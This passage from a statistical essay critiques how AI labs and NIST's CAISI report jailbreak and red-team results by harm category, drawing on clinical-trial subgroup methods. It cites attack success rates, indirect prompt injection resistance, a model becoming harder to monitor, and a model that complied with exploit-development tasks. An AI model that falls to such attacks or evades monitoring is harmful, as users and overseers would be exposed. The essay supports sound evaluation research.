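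Adding categories had a large effect too. With this update, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, and ran them on the August model as well. Safe answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% for psychosis or mania. The unweighted average rose by 13.2 points across all 13 categories, but by 5.4 without the two new ones. OpenAI had designed the update to improve these areas, so testing them made sense, and publishing the August scores exposed a serious weakness in a model already in use. But the 13.2-point rise is an average over a list of harms that OpenAI drew up with the improvement in mind.

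The addendum gives no margins of error or prompt counts, which makes the small changes hard to interpret. The share of safe answers fell from 93.3% to 92.5% on extremism and rose from 78.0% to 79.1% on threatening hate. If each model were tested on a separate sample of prompts, distinguishing the first change from chance would take about 8,000 prompts per model, and the second would take more than 10,000. Running the same prompts on both models would reduce those numbers, but without more information neither change deserves much weight. For attack planning with images, the fall from 100% to 99.5% could be a single failure in 200 prompts.

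OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses a different selection of categories. Its fixed jailbreak tests cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, of which only violence was a jailbreak category in the October 2025 addendum. The addendum also reported a rate for sexual content and a combined rate for abuse, disinformation and hate. The Astra tests have neither, and OpenAI does not explain the change in the system card. There is an innocent explanation, since biology and cybersecurity are obvious priorities for a model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber capability. Still, readers can't tell from the two sets of results whether jailbreaks for hateful content became more or less effective over the year.

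Hate does appear in the card's image tests, where Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI writes that Astra's performance "generally improved" and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". It does not say whether the improvements in the same test are statistically significant. Elsewhere it describes "significant gains" on conversations about self-harm and violence and calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks, but does not make clear whether it means statistical significance in either case.

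In the same card, OpenAI prints 95% confidence intervals for the fixed jailbreak tests, so readers can check those gains themselves. Some gains are also large enough to need little checking. Resistance to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. But for the image tests, OpenAI states a standard for the decline and none for the gains.

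This matters because a test applied only to declines makes good news almost automatic. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one in 20 categories. By chance, about half of the rates will go up and half will go down. If the company reports the rises as improvements and dismisses every fall that is not statistically significant, it can say "as good or better in all 20 categories" about 60% of the time. (Each category has a 2.5% chance of a significant fall, and 0.975^20 is 0.60.)

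A decline in a safety score can also be real without being statistically significant. In October 2025 OpenAI's model gave safe answers to 99.0% of the hate prompts in the image test, which would be two failures if there were 200 prompts. If the next model failed on six of 200, the failure rate would have tripled, but the p-value would be about 0.28. The change would not be statistically significant, but it would be wrong to conclude that nothing had changed. Reporting a confidence interval for the change would let readers see how large a decline is consistent with the data.

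Comparisons with older models have a different problem. The attacker models that generated the prompts for the fixed jailbreak tests were told to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says that those models' lower scores are therefore expected. If two equally safe models each fail on 10% of requests and their failures are unrelated, a test made only of requests that the older model failed would give it a score of 0% and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI's test is less extreme, and half of its prompts came from an attacker that played no part in generating Astra's training data. This guards against Astra having learned the attacks in advance, but Astra still has the advantage of facing prompts designed to get past other models.

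OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter page for the same release, repeats that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" but gives no rates to support this, by category or overall. It does report some unfavorable findings, including that Astra has become harder to monitor.

### What Anthropic reports by category

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers more categories in its main test but reports fewer separate figures. The company sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and pooled the results. Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.34% (±0.16 points) of the requests, compared with 97.46% (±0.13 points) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

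That decline of 1.12 points is much too large to be chance. Anthropic calls the rate "slightly below that of recent models" and describes the two models' overall performance as broadly comparable. Whether the decline is slight depends on the comparison, since harmful responses rose from 2.54% to 3.66% of the total, a 44% increase. OpenAI excused a decline because it might be chance, whereas Anthropic reported a clearly real decline and treated it as small. It is reasonable to consider both chance and size, but a company that can choose between them after seeing the results will nearly always be able to use one to excuse a decline.

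Anthropic attributes the gap mainly to illegal substances and disordered eating, where the model sometimes gave too much practical detail, including personal numerical targets in conversations about disordered eating. The main table gives only the pooled decline of 1.12 points, which may make the problem look milder than it was. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, and the whole decline from Opus 4.8 came from those two, their harmless rates would have fallen by about nine points on average.

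Some harms get their own tables, including child safety, where results depend on the form of the test. Opus 5 handled 100% of single harmful requests safely but behaved appropriately in only 86% of longer conversations. The rate for longer conversations rose to 99% with the instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer site. A summary could therefore use correct figures from the same pages to describe child safety as either solved or a continuing weakness.

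Anthropic charts results for longer conversations separately by risk area and warns that "scores should not be compared across categories", because each area has its own grading rules. A lower score for one harm may just mean stricter grading. Readers therefore can't use the scores to identify the worst category, but they can still compare models within each one.

To judge whether a particular harm has become more likely, a reader needs the rate for that category and its margin of error. In October 2025 OpenAI published rates for every category but no margins of error. Anthropic reported margins of error for its main test in 2026 without breaking the results down by category.

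### The DeepSeek evaluation

Governments also choose which harm categories to test. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of "overtly malicious requests" under "a common jailbreaking technique", compared with 8% for US reference models.

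In the announcement, NIST does not describe the requests or the technique further, explain how CAISI chose the technique, or give rates by type of harm. The announcement summarises a longer technical report, so the evaluation may have covered these details. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, writes that the requests included phishing and malware and that CAISI used public jailbreak prompts. Ticong gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the US models. NIST's figure of 94% is just below the DeepSeek range, so the two accounts may describe slightly different measures.

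The missing breakdown matters much less for DeepSeek's R1-0528 than for the US models. R1-0528 responded to 94% of requests overall and refused only 6%. Even if every refusal fell in a single category that made up a fifth of the test, the model would still have responded to 70% of the requests in that category, so no sizeable category can have been safe. The US models responded to 8% overall, so their rate in a category of the same size could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The announcement therefore supports the claim that DeepSeek's model was weak across the harms tested, but it cannot show that the US models were strong on all of them.

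NIST used DeepSeek's most secure model, which avoided exaggerating its headline finding by reporting the weakest. SecurityWeek reports a similar result from Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania. Their automated jailbreak succeeded on all 50 HarmBench prompts against DeepSeek R1, compared with 26% against OpenAI's o1. A breakdown by category would add nothing for R1, since a 100% overall rate means 100% in every category tested. For o1, 26% is 13 of the 50 prompts, which could all belong to two of HarmBench's seven categories or be spread across all seven.

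In the table above, attacks succeeded on 45.3% of requests to DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale and 9.6% of requests to its V3.2, so these results do not justify a general statement about DeepSeek as a company.

Critics suspected political motives. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a "hit piece". He objected that CAISI used private benchmarks, which nobody else can reproduce, and left out other open models and older American ones. The suspicion had some basis. NIST's announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", and the government had commissioned the work as part of a plan for American leadership in AI. The complaint about private benchmarks is accurate but incomplete, since NIST confirms that it used both private and public ones.

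But the claim about open models is wrong, because NIST lists OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, among the four US models. Hartford calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but in the tests by Fang and colleagues described earlier, 30 attacks succeeded on it only 9.1% of the time on average. Hartford, who discloses that he makes uncensored models, offers no evidence that CAISI tried other requests or jailbreaks and dropped the results. According to MeriTalk, CAISI acknowledged that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

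CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a fuller account. Its cyber test consists of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, which CAISI ran without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. Biology is reported separately. These details don't show what CAISI did with DeepSeek in 2025, but they let a reader see what the choice of requests can hide.

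GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, even under the best jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks in which it had to develop working exploits for software flaws, with no malicious purpose stated. The model would have looked well protected against cyber misuse in a report that covered only the openly malicious requests, and unprotected in one that covered only the exploit tasks. On sensitive biology questions, it complied less often than the other Chinese models in the test and more often than the American ones.

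Choosing the best jailbreak on the same requests used to score it can also inflate the result. If 30 jailbreaks each worked on 10% of requests, independently, the best of them would succeed on about 22% of a set of 30 requests. CAISI avoided this in its agent hijacking tests by selecting the best attack on a separate development set, but it doesn't mention this step in its description of the cyber test.

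### Why a category may be missing

Testers can have good reasons to leave a category out. A test is saturated when every recent model gets nearly full marks, so it no longer separates better models from worse ones. OpenAI gives this reason for retiring two older prompt-injection tests and for moving from its standard content tests to harder ones. Harder tests make a model's scores look worse, so a company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to switch to them. But after a test is dropped, a later decline on it would go unnoticed. OpenAI partly addresses this by checking that Astra still resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, and Anthropic still reports its child safety results even though they are at 100%.

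Money is another reason, because each extra category needs new prompts, people who know the subject to review them, and more runs of every attack on every model. A team with a fixed budget may do better to test three harms properly than 30 with a handful of prompts each.

Some details are also dangerous to publish. A list of biology questions that a model answers, with the wording that got past its refusals, would help the people the test is meant to stop. CAISI describes its biology set only as "select sensitive biological queries", but gives the number and general topics of its cyber requests. Keeping the prompts secret is easy to defend, but there seems to be less reason to withhold the number of prompts or the name of a category, since neither helps an attacker much.

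These reasons can all be true, but someone who had seen a bad result could give the same ones. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra have no separate rates for hate or sexual content, Anthropic pooled 16 policy areas in its main table, and NIST's announcement has no breakdown by harm. None of this shows that anyone dropped a category because of its results. To show that, an outsider would need a dated list of the categories the testers intended to report, and such plans are rarely public. The lack of public plans also hurts honest developers. If OpenAI left hate out of the jailbreak tests before it had any results, it has no published plan to prove it.

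## What did clinical trials learn about subgroup claims?

A famous warning about subgroups comes from a trial in which aspirin clearly worked. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported on 17,187 people admitted to hospital with a suspected heart attack. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to take aspirin for a month and half to take a placebo. A separate random draw decided who also received streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes (9.4%), compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo (11.8%). Aspirin cut the odds of death (the number who died divided by the number who survived) by 23%.

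The team then divided the same patients by star sign:

| Star sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo | Odds of death on aspirin (± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | 9% higher (±13) |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 | 28% lower (±5) |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 | 23% lower (±4) |

*Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) explains how a trial team produced a result in which aspirin appeared to be useless for people born under Gemini or Libra. The team calculated aspirin's effect separately for each of the 12 star signs. The estimates ranged from no effect for Gemini and Libra to a halving of deaths for Capricorn. The team then pooled the signs that looked least promising.

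An interaction test, which checks whether an effect differs between subgroups by more than chance would explain, would not have exposed the trick. If about a sixth of the patients were Geminis or Libras, a rough interaction test on these deaths gives a p-value of 0.002, which looks convincing. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12, and the chance that at least one pair would look this bad for aspirin is up to 7%. It is higher if the team could also have chosen one sign or three.

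The ISIS-2 team concluded that the best estimate for a patient born under Gemini is the result for all patients. They were almost as sceptical about two medical subgroups. Aspirin seemed to have no effect on deaths among diabetics or among people with an earlier heart attack, and these differences were about as large as the astrological one. But aspirin had clearly prevented further attacks in the second group (38 among 1,454 patients, compared with 66 among 1,483 on placebo), so it would be strange if it did nothing for their survival.

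In another example, the GISSI trial showed that streptokinase saved lives overall, but its benefit was not statistically significant in patients who arrived more than six hours after their pain began. ISIS-2 later found a significant reduction in deaths among late arrivals too, so a doctor who had concluded from GISSI that late treatment was pointless would have been wrong. The ISIS-2 team wrote that "lack of evidence of benefit" in one subgroup is not good "evidence of lack of benefit".

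### Aspirin for women, and two harder cases

*Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes the first large trial of aspirin in people who had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. The investigators reported that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women. For many years afterwards, many physicians did not give aspirin to women with this kind of disease. Later trials and pooled analyses did not reproduce the difference.

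A more recent case, still in dispute, concerns durvalumab, an immune therapy for lung cancer. Researchers suspected it might work less well in tumours with little PD-L1, a protein on the surface of cancer cells. Ninomiya, Miura and colleagues (2025) report in *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* that, among patients in the main trial with PD-L1 on less than 1% of tumour cells, the death rate was 36% higher with the drug, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 21% lower to 134% higher. Among the other patients, the death rate was 47% lower with the drug. The European Medicines Agency then approved it only for this second group.

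A rough interaction test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.005, so chance is not an obvious explanation. But the trial team carried out the analysis afterwards, at the agency's request. They had not required a PD-L1 test for every patient, and in the low PD-L1 group the durvalumab and placebo patients were poorly matched in other respects. If the finding is wrong, some patients are missing a drug that would help them.

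Subgroup analysis can also lead to real discoveries. *Seeing the Trees From the Forest* traces the history of another group of lung cancer drugs, which block a growth signal called EGFR. Guidelines first recommended them as a third choice for all patients with advanced disease. Subgroup results then pointed to people who had smoked little or never, and eventually to those whose tumours had a mutation in the EGFR gene, for whom the drugs became the first choice. A ban on looking at subgroups would have delayed this discovery. Smoking history was only a rough proxy for the mutation, which is a good reason to treat an early subgroup finding as a lead to investigate.

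### How common are weak subgroup claims?

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites two surveys of published trials. CONSORT is a checklist of what a trial report should contain, and many medical journals endorse it. In one survey, 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, and 42% of those 35 used interaction tests. In the other, 27 of 72 surgical trials reported a total of 54 subgroup analyses. The investigators devised 91% of these analyses after seeing the data and used an interaction test for only 6%.

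Sun, Briel and colleagues (2009) report in *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* that investigators in the surgical trials claimed a difference between subgroups in 39 of the 54 analyses but tested for a difference in only three analyses, so at least 36 of the claims were untested. Sun and colleagues also mention a report of a heart trial with 23 subgroup variables and 17 outcomes, enough for 391 combinations.

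Two other surveys cover different diseases. *High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials* (Vollenweider, Boyd and Puhan, 2011) examined trials of common treatments for four chronic diseases. *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* (Rodríguez-Ramallo, Báez-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2022) examined only drug trials with subgroup analyses for high blood pressure in the lungs.

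| Trials surveyed | How many reported subgroup analyses | How many of those used an interaction test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in four leading journals, 1997 | 35 | 42% |
| 72 in surgery, 2000–2003 | 27 | 6% (of 54 analyses) |
| 161 in chronic disease, 1966–2009 | 27% | 23% |
| 30 in pulmonary hypertension, 2000–2020 | All, by selection | 37% |

Most of these trials are old, and practice may be better now. Rodríguez-Ramallo and colleagues found that most measures improved over the 20 years they studied. Still, of the 13 subgroup claims they found, 12 met four or fewer of ten standard criteria for credibility. Of the 11 trials that made those claims, only four had clearly succeeded on their main outcome. When a drug fails overall, investigators have an obvious reason to look for patients in whom it worked.

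Rodríguez-Ramallo and colleagues also compared publications with protocols, the plans that investigators write before a trial. They could obtain protocols for only eight of the 30 trials, and all eight differed from the published article. Six articles reported fewer subgroup analyses than the protocol listed. The other two included analyses that were missing from the protocol and described them as "pre-specified". Eight trials are too few to give a reliable rate, and some investigators may have dropped analyses only to save space. But readers of the two articles with added analyses would have needed the protocol to discover that the "pre-specified" label was wrong.

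The most direct way to check a subgroup claim is to see whether the difference appears again in new patients. Hopewell and colleagues describe independent corroboration of these claims as poor. Schandelmaier and colleagues write that successful replications seem to be rare, and that attempts do too. The lack of attempts makes the rarity of successes harder to interpret, because a claim that nobody has retested could still be true. Attempts are rare mostly because of cost. *Seeing the Trees From the Forest* reports that confirmatory trials are expensive, and that cancer guidelines sometimes include or exclude patients based on a subgroup analysis without one.

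### The rules, and the reason for each

Trial specialists responded with a set of rules, which appear in similar form in CONSORT 2025, in Peto's article and in the ICEMAN manual.

Investigators should examine few subgroups, because each one adds another chance of a false positive. The trials in the pulmonary hypertension review reported a median of six subgroup analyses. With six independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. Peto would take seriously only one subgroup analysis per trial and warns that several can still give "importantly wrong answers" even if the protocol lists them. Planning many subgroups in advance is therefore only partly better than searching without a plan.

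They should also name the subgroups before seeing any results, because choosing one afterwards amounts to testing them all, as it did for the tester who noticed fraud at 80%. CONSORT 2025 therefore has authors separate planned from unplanned analyses in both the methods and the results, though it does not forbid unplanned ones.

The plan should state which subgroup investigators expect to benefit more, and why. Chance is equally likely to favour either subgroup, so stating a direction in advance rules out half of the false positives. Giving a reason in advance also prevents investigators from inventing a theory to fit whatever they find. The ISIS-2 protocol singled out one subgroup analysis, the effect of streptokinase by hours since the pain began, because animal studies had suggested that early treatment would work best. Streptokinase reduced the odds of death by 35% within four hours,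 16% at five to 12 hours and 21% at 13 to 24 hours. The benefit was largest with early treatment, as predicted, but it did not decline steadily with delay. The investigators who reported that aspirin failed in women may have planned to look at men and women separately, but they had not predicted which sex would benefit more.

Investigators should compare the subgroups with one another. The common mistake is to test each subgroup separately and report a difference when one result is significant and the other is not. Suppose a drug works equally well in men and women, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect in each sex. The chance of a significant result in exactly one sex is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the trial is smaller and each chance is 50%, half of all such trials will seem to show that the drug works in only one sex. An interaction test, which the next section explains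 how to calculate, avoids this error. Interaction tests often miss real differences, so Hopewell and colleagues want authors to give the size of the difference with a confidence interval as well as a p-value.

Finally, authors should report every subgroup they examined, including those that showed no significant effect. A significant result is decent evidence if only one subgroup was tested, but if 20 were tested, chance alone would produce one on average at the 5% level. If authors report only the significant result, readers can't tell how many subgroups were tested.

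### ICEMAN, question by question

ICEMAN turns these rules into a form for judging a single claim. Before starting, the user picks one outcome, one measure of effect and one variable that might alter the effect, such as age. Whether the effect varies with that variable can depend on the measure chosen. In one trial, a diabetes prevention programme reduced the risk by a similar proportion in everyone, but it prevented far more cases among people at high risk because more of them would otherwise have become ill.

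For a randomised trial, the form then has five main questions, each with four possible answers from least to most credible:

1. Did the investigators correctly predict the direction of the difference? The best answer requires a protocol that states the prediction. A claim gets the worst answer if someone thought of it afterwards or if the result contradicts the prediction. In a trial of vasopressin for septic shock, the investigators expected more benefit in severe cases, but the drug seemed to do better in milder ones.
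2. Does earlier evidence support it? Two trials found that a low-carbohydrate diet had an advantage over a low-fat one in people who secrete a lot of insulin, which counts as strong support. Most claims have little or no earlier evidence either way. The worst answer is for claims that earlier trials contradict.
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation? The dividing lines are p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, which Schandelmaier and colleagues admit are arbitrary. A trial of tranexamic acid in bleeding patients easily passes the strictest. The drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% when patients received it within an hour and seemed to increase them after three hours, with a p-value below 0.0001.
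4. Did the investigators test only a few variables, or allow for the number in their analysis? The user should count the candidates, preferably in the protocol, and watch for other ways of multiplying the tests, such as extra outcomes or time points.
5. If the variable is a continuous one such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut points? An investigator who can split patients at 60, 65 or 70 has three chances of finding a difference. Splitting also discards information, since it treats a patient of 66 like one of 90. Hopewell and colleagues prefer a model of how the effect changes across the whole range.

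An optional question covers anything else that bears on the claim, and the user then rates its overall credibility from very low to high.

The star-sign result shows why the form needs more than one question. The rough test above gave a p-value of 0.002, which would earn the best answer to question 3. But the ISIS-2 team had predicted nothing about Geminis, had no earlier evidence and had searched through 12 signs. Schandelmaier and colleagues use the case as an example of the worst answer to question 1.

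### Does a harm category resemble a group of patients?

The comparison with red teaming works if the attack is the treatment, the plain request is the placebo and the harm category is the subgroup. The effect of an attack is then the rise above the baseline rate, and a category's attack success rate alone is like the death rate among treated patients. In the MLCommons run, indiscriminate weapons and sexual content had almost the same attack success rate, but the attacks raised the rate for weapons and slightly lowered it for sexual content, which a summary without baselines would not show. Some trial reports also omit the comparison. Vollenweider and colleagues found that 10% of the trials they examined reported only how patients changed within each treatment group, with no comparison between groups.

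The trial rule that subgroups should be defined by facts the treatment cannot change also applies directly to red teaming. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a trial in which intensive insulin treatment seemed to harm patients who left intensive care within three days and help those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two arms were no longer comparable. A red team would make the same mistake if it compared attacks only on long answers, or only on conversations where the model did not refuse at first, because an attack can affect both answer length and initial refusal.

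The comparison is weaker for harm categories, because an evaluator decides where "fraud" ends and "privacy" begins and which prompts go into each, whereas a patient's age and sex are facts that exist before the trial. The nearest equivalent in medicine is choosing a cut point for age. Naming "fraud" in advance therefore gives little protection if the team can still move prompts between categories after seeing the results.

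Another problem is that the prompts, like those in the MLCommons run, are seldom a random sample. Trial patients are not a random sample either; ISIS-2, for example, enrolled people whose doctors were unsure whether they needed the drugs. But those people had real heart attacks, whereas someone has to write or select every harmful prompt. Two teams that each write 24 fraud prompts might produce quite different tests. Testing more models does not solve this, because they all receive the same prompts.

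Peto's advice to trust the overall result also needs changing for red-team results. The advice is clearly right for star signs, and for medical subgroups the ISIS-2 team thought that a treatment's effect would often vary in size but seldom in direction. With language models, we have good reason to expect large differences between harms, because developers train models to handle particular ones. OpenAI's October 2025 update, for example, targeted emotional reliance and psychosis. A red team that assumed every category was close to the average could miss a serious weakness. A noisy result for one harm category still deserves some scepticism, but less than a result for one star sign.

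Red teams have an advantage over clinical investigators because they can send the same prompt with and without the attack. A heart attack patient either takes aspirin or does not, so investigators can compare only groups of different people. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 fraud prompts in plain form and 35 of 100 under attack. If these were two separate sets of prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point rise would run from about 3 to 27 points. If they were the same prompts, and the model still answered all of the original 20 under attack, the interval would run from about 8 to 22 points. It would narrow less if the attack stopped the model from answering some of the original 20.

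Red teams can also collect new data more easily than trial investigators can. ISIS-2 took almost three years to enrol its patients. A red team that sees an attack succeed on eight of ten fraud prompts, but on only 50% of prompts overall, can write 30 new fraud prompts and test the attack on them. If the true rate for fraud is 50%, 20 or more successes would occur only 5% of the time, and if it is 80%, they would occur 97% of the time. The true rate may well be lower than the first result, and at 65% the team would reach 20 successes only about half the time, so a larger second test would be wise. Some attacks need too much computing for this, and the new prompts also need expert review. For most attacks, though, a red team has much less excuse than a trial investigator for publishing a surprising subgroup result without checking it.

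Because red-team data are easy to collect, it is also easier for a team to cheat or mislead itself. Nobody could run ISIS-2 20 times and publish the best result, but a red team could do that with its second test. If fraud is no weaker than the other categories and each test has a 5% chance of suggesting that it is, a team that keeps trying has a 64% chance of getting a false confirmation within 20 attempts. A reader who sees only the last attempt can't know about the others.

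## When does an attack really work better on one harm category than another?

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 fraud prompts in plain form and to 35 of 100 different fraud prompts under attack. For hate prompts, the figures are 20 and 30. These results provide little support for the claim that the attack works on fraud but not on hate, because the rises of 15 and 10 points differ by only 5 points. A report might well make that claim anyway, because the rise for fraud has a p-value of 0.02 and the rise for hate has one of 0.10.

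To test those 5 points, an analyst needs the standard error of each rise, which is the typical size of its chance error:

- standard error of the difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)
- z = (first effect − second effect) ÷ standard error of the difference

The standard errors are 6.2 and 6.1 points, so the difference has a standard error of 8.7 points. Both z and the p-value are 0.57. The 95% confidence interval runs from −12 to 22 points, so the attack could work much better on fraud or noticeably better on hate.

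*Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) applies this interaction test to hormone replacement therapy. The therapy cut the risk of certain fractures by 33% in trials where the women's average age was under 60 (p = 0.03) and by 12% in trials of older women (p = 0.22). The trials gave no good evidence that the effect depended on age, even though only the result for younger women was statistically significant. Because these are ratios, the test compares their logarithms, which are −0.40 and −0.13, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.11. This gives a z of −1.24 and a p-value of 0.2.

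Two results can have very different p-values without differing significantly from each other. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that a result with p = 0.005 is 2.8 standard errors from zero and one with p = 0.2 is 1.3. If they come from two identical experiments, the z-score for their difference is only 1.5 ÷ √2, or about 1.1, which gives a p-value of 0.28.

Researchers often make this mistake. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that could have tested whether a treatment affected males and females differently, and found that only 29% tested for that difference. Most of the others compared the significance results for each sex. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known experiment in which the hormone oxytocin significantly affected how much money people transferred in a game of trust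 (p = 0.04) but not in a similar game without trust (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing the difference between the games.

Altman and Bland add that the formula works only if the two estimates are independent. Red teams can easily break this condition, for example by comparing fraud with an overall average that includes fraud. The right comparison is fraud against all the other categories.

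### Why the test needs so much data

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) calculates how much data it takes to compare a treatment's effects in two subgroups. In a study with N observations, half of them under treatment, the overall effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 observations each. Its standard error is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single outcome. The difference between the effects in two equal subgroups involves four averages of N/4 observations each, and its standard error is 4σ/√N. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so a study needs four times the data to measure this difference as precisely as the overall effect.

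The difference between categories is usually also smaller than the average effect. If an attack adds 25 points on fraud and 15 on hate, the average effect is 20 points and the difference is 10. Detecting a difference half the size of the average effect takes another four times as much data, for a total of 16 times what the average effect requires. The total depends on how large the difference is assumed to be. With rises of 30 and 10 points the factor is 4, and with rises of 40 and 0 it is 1, so a red team can detect that a category is completely immune with no more data than it needs for the overall effect.

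A study with an 80% chance of detecting an attack's overall effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference between harm categories that is half as large. When it detects one, its estimate of the difference is too large by a factor of more than three on average, because of the winner's curse.

*Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) used simulated trials to compare interaction tests with separate tests of each subgroup. When the true effect was the same in both subgroups, interaction tests found a difference in 5% of trials, the intended rate, while separate tests produced an apparent difference in 7% to 66%. For true differences smaller than a fifth of the overall effect, the interaction test needed at least 100 times as much data as a test of the overall effect. The group's later article, *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*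 (2004), reports that a trial with 80% power to detect the overall effect has 29% power to detect a subgroup difference of the same size.

Red teams usually have more than two categories, which further increases the data they need. To compare one of m equal-sized categories with all the others as precisely as it estimates the overall effect, a team needs m² ÷ (m − 1) times as much data. This factor is 4 for two categories and 12.1 for eleven. If the difference is half the size of the overall effect, the factor for eleven categories rises to about 48.

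A non-significant interaction test is poor evidence that an attack works equally well across harm categories. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such tests can give "a false sense of consistency", because trials are rarely large enough to detect the differences.

If regression software codes fraud as 0 and hate as 1, the coefficient labelled "attack" is the attack's effect on fraud alone, but analysts can mistake it for an average over both. A reader's comment under the 2023 post describes this mistake in a study of hospital leadership. Leadership was associated with more learning from safety incidents in small hospitals and had an estimated effect of about zero in large ones, but the researchers concluded that leadership matters in general and more so in small hospitals.

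### Eleven categories at once

With eleven categories there are 55 pairs to compare, and testing all of them invites false positives. The heterogeneity statistic Q tests all the categories together:

Q = sum over categories of (category effect − weighted mean effect)² ÷ standard error²

Each category's weight in the mean is 1 ÷ standard error², so precise estimates count for more. If the attack has the same effect on every category, Q averages about one less than the number of categories, which is called the degrees of freedom. With eleven categories that is 10, and Q would exceed 18.3 in only 5% of runs. With two categories, Q equals z².

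Maple and colleagues' table for the MLCommons run has enough data to compare the attacks' effect across harm categories. In each category, eight models each answered 24 plain prompts, for 192 answers. The published rates under attack are consistent with 24 × 8 × 11 = 2,112 answers per category, with a handful missing in some. The rise, which MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap, is the attack success rate minus the baseline rate. The last two columns below are added here and calculated as if every answer were independent.

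| Harm category | Baseline rate | Attack success rate | Rise (points) | Standard error | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 1.21 | 16.2 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 1.59 | 6.2 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 | 2.23 | 0.4 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 | 2.05 | 0.1 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 1.78 | 0.1 |
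| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 2.67 | 0.4 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 | 2.46 | 0.6 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 2.90 | 4.5 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 | 2.89 | 6.5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 | 2.63 | 9.9 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 3.02 | 18.2 |

For violent crimes, the squared standard error of the rise is 0.0156 × 0.9844 ÷ 192 + 0.1667 × 0.8333 ÷ 2,112, so the standard error is 1.21 points. The weighted mean rise is 10.26 points. It is higher than the plain average of 7.57 because rates near 0% have small standard errors, so the categories with the largest rises get the most weight. The rise for violent crimes is 4.85 points above the weighted mean, and (4.85 ÷ 1.21)² is about 16.

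The contributions add up to a Q of 63, on 10 degrees of freedom. If the attacks worked equally well on every category and all answers were independent, a Q this large would occur about once in a billion runs. Q is still 52 when every category is given the same standard error, so the unusual weights don't explain the result.

A large Q shows that some categories differ, but not which ones. The top two are only 0.9 points apart, with a standard error of 2.0, so we can't tell from the table which category the attacks worked best on. Comparing defamation and hate by their separate p-values would repeat the error from the start of this section. The p-value is 0.0007 for the rise in defamation and 0.16 for the rise in hate, but 0.27 for the difference between them. Relying on whether intervals overlap can lead to the opposite error, missing a difference. The 95% intervals for non-violent crimes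 (7.2 to 16.0) and hate (−1.6 to 9.8) overlap, but the difference between the two has a p-value of 0.04.

### Twenty-four prompts or 2,112 answers?

Each category's 2,112 attacked answers were not independent, because they all came from 24 base prompts, with 88 answers to each. If one of those prompts is barely harmful, most models will answer it under most attacks, which will raise the category's rate for a reason that has little to do with the category.

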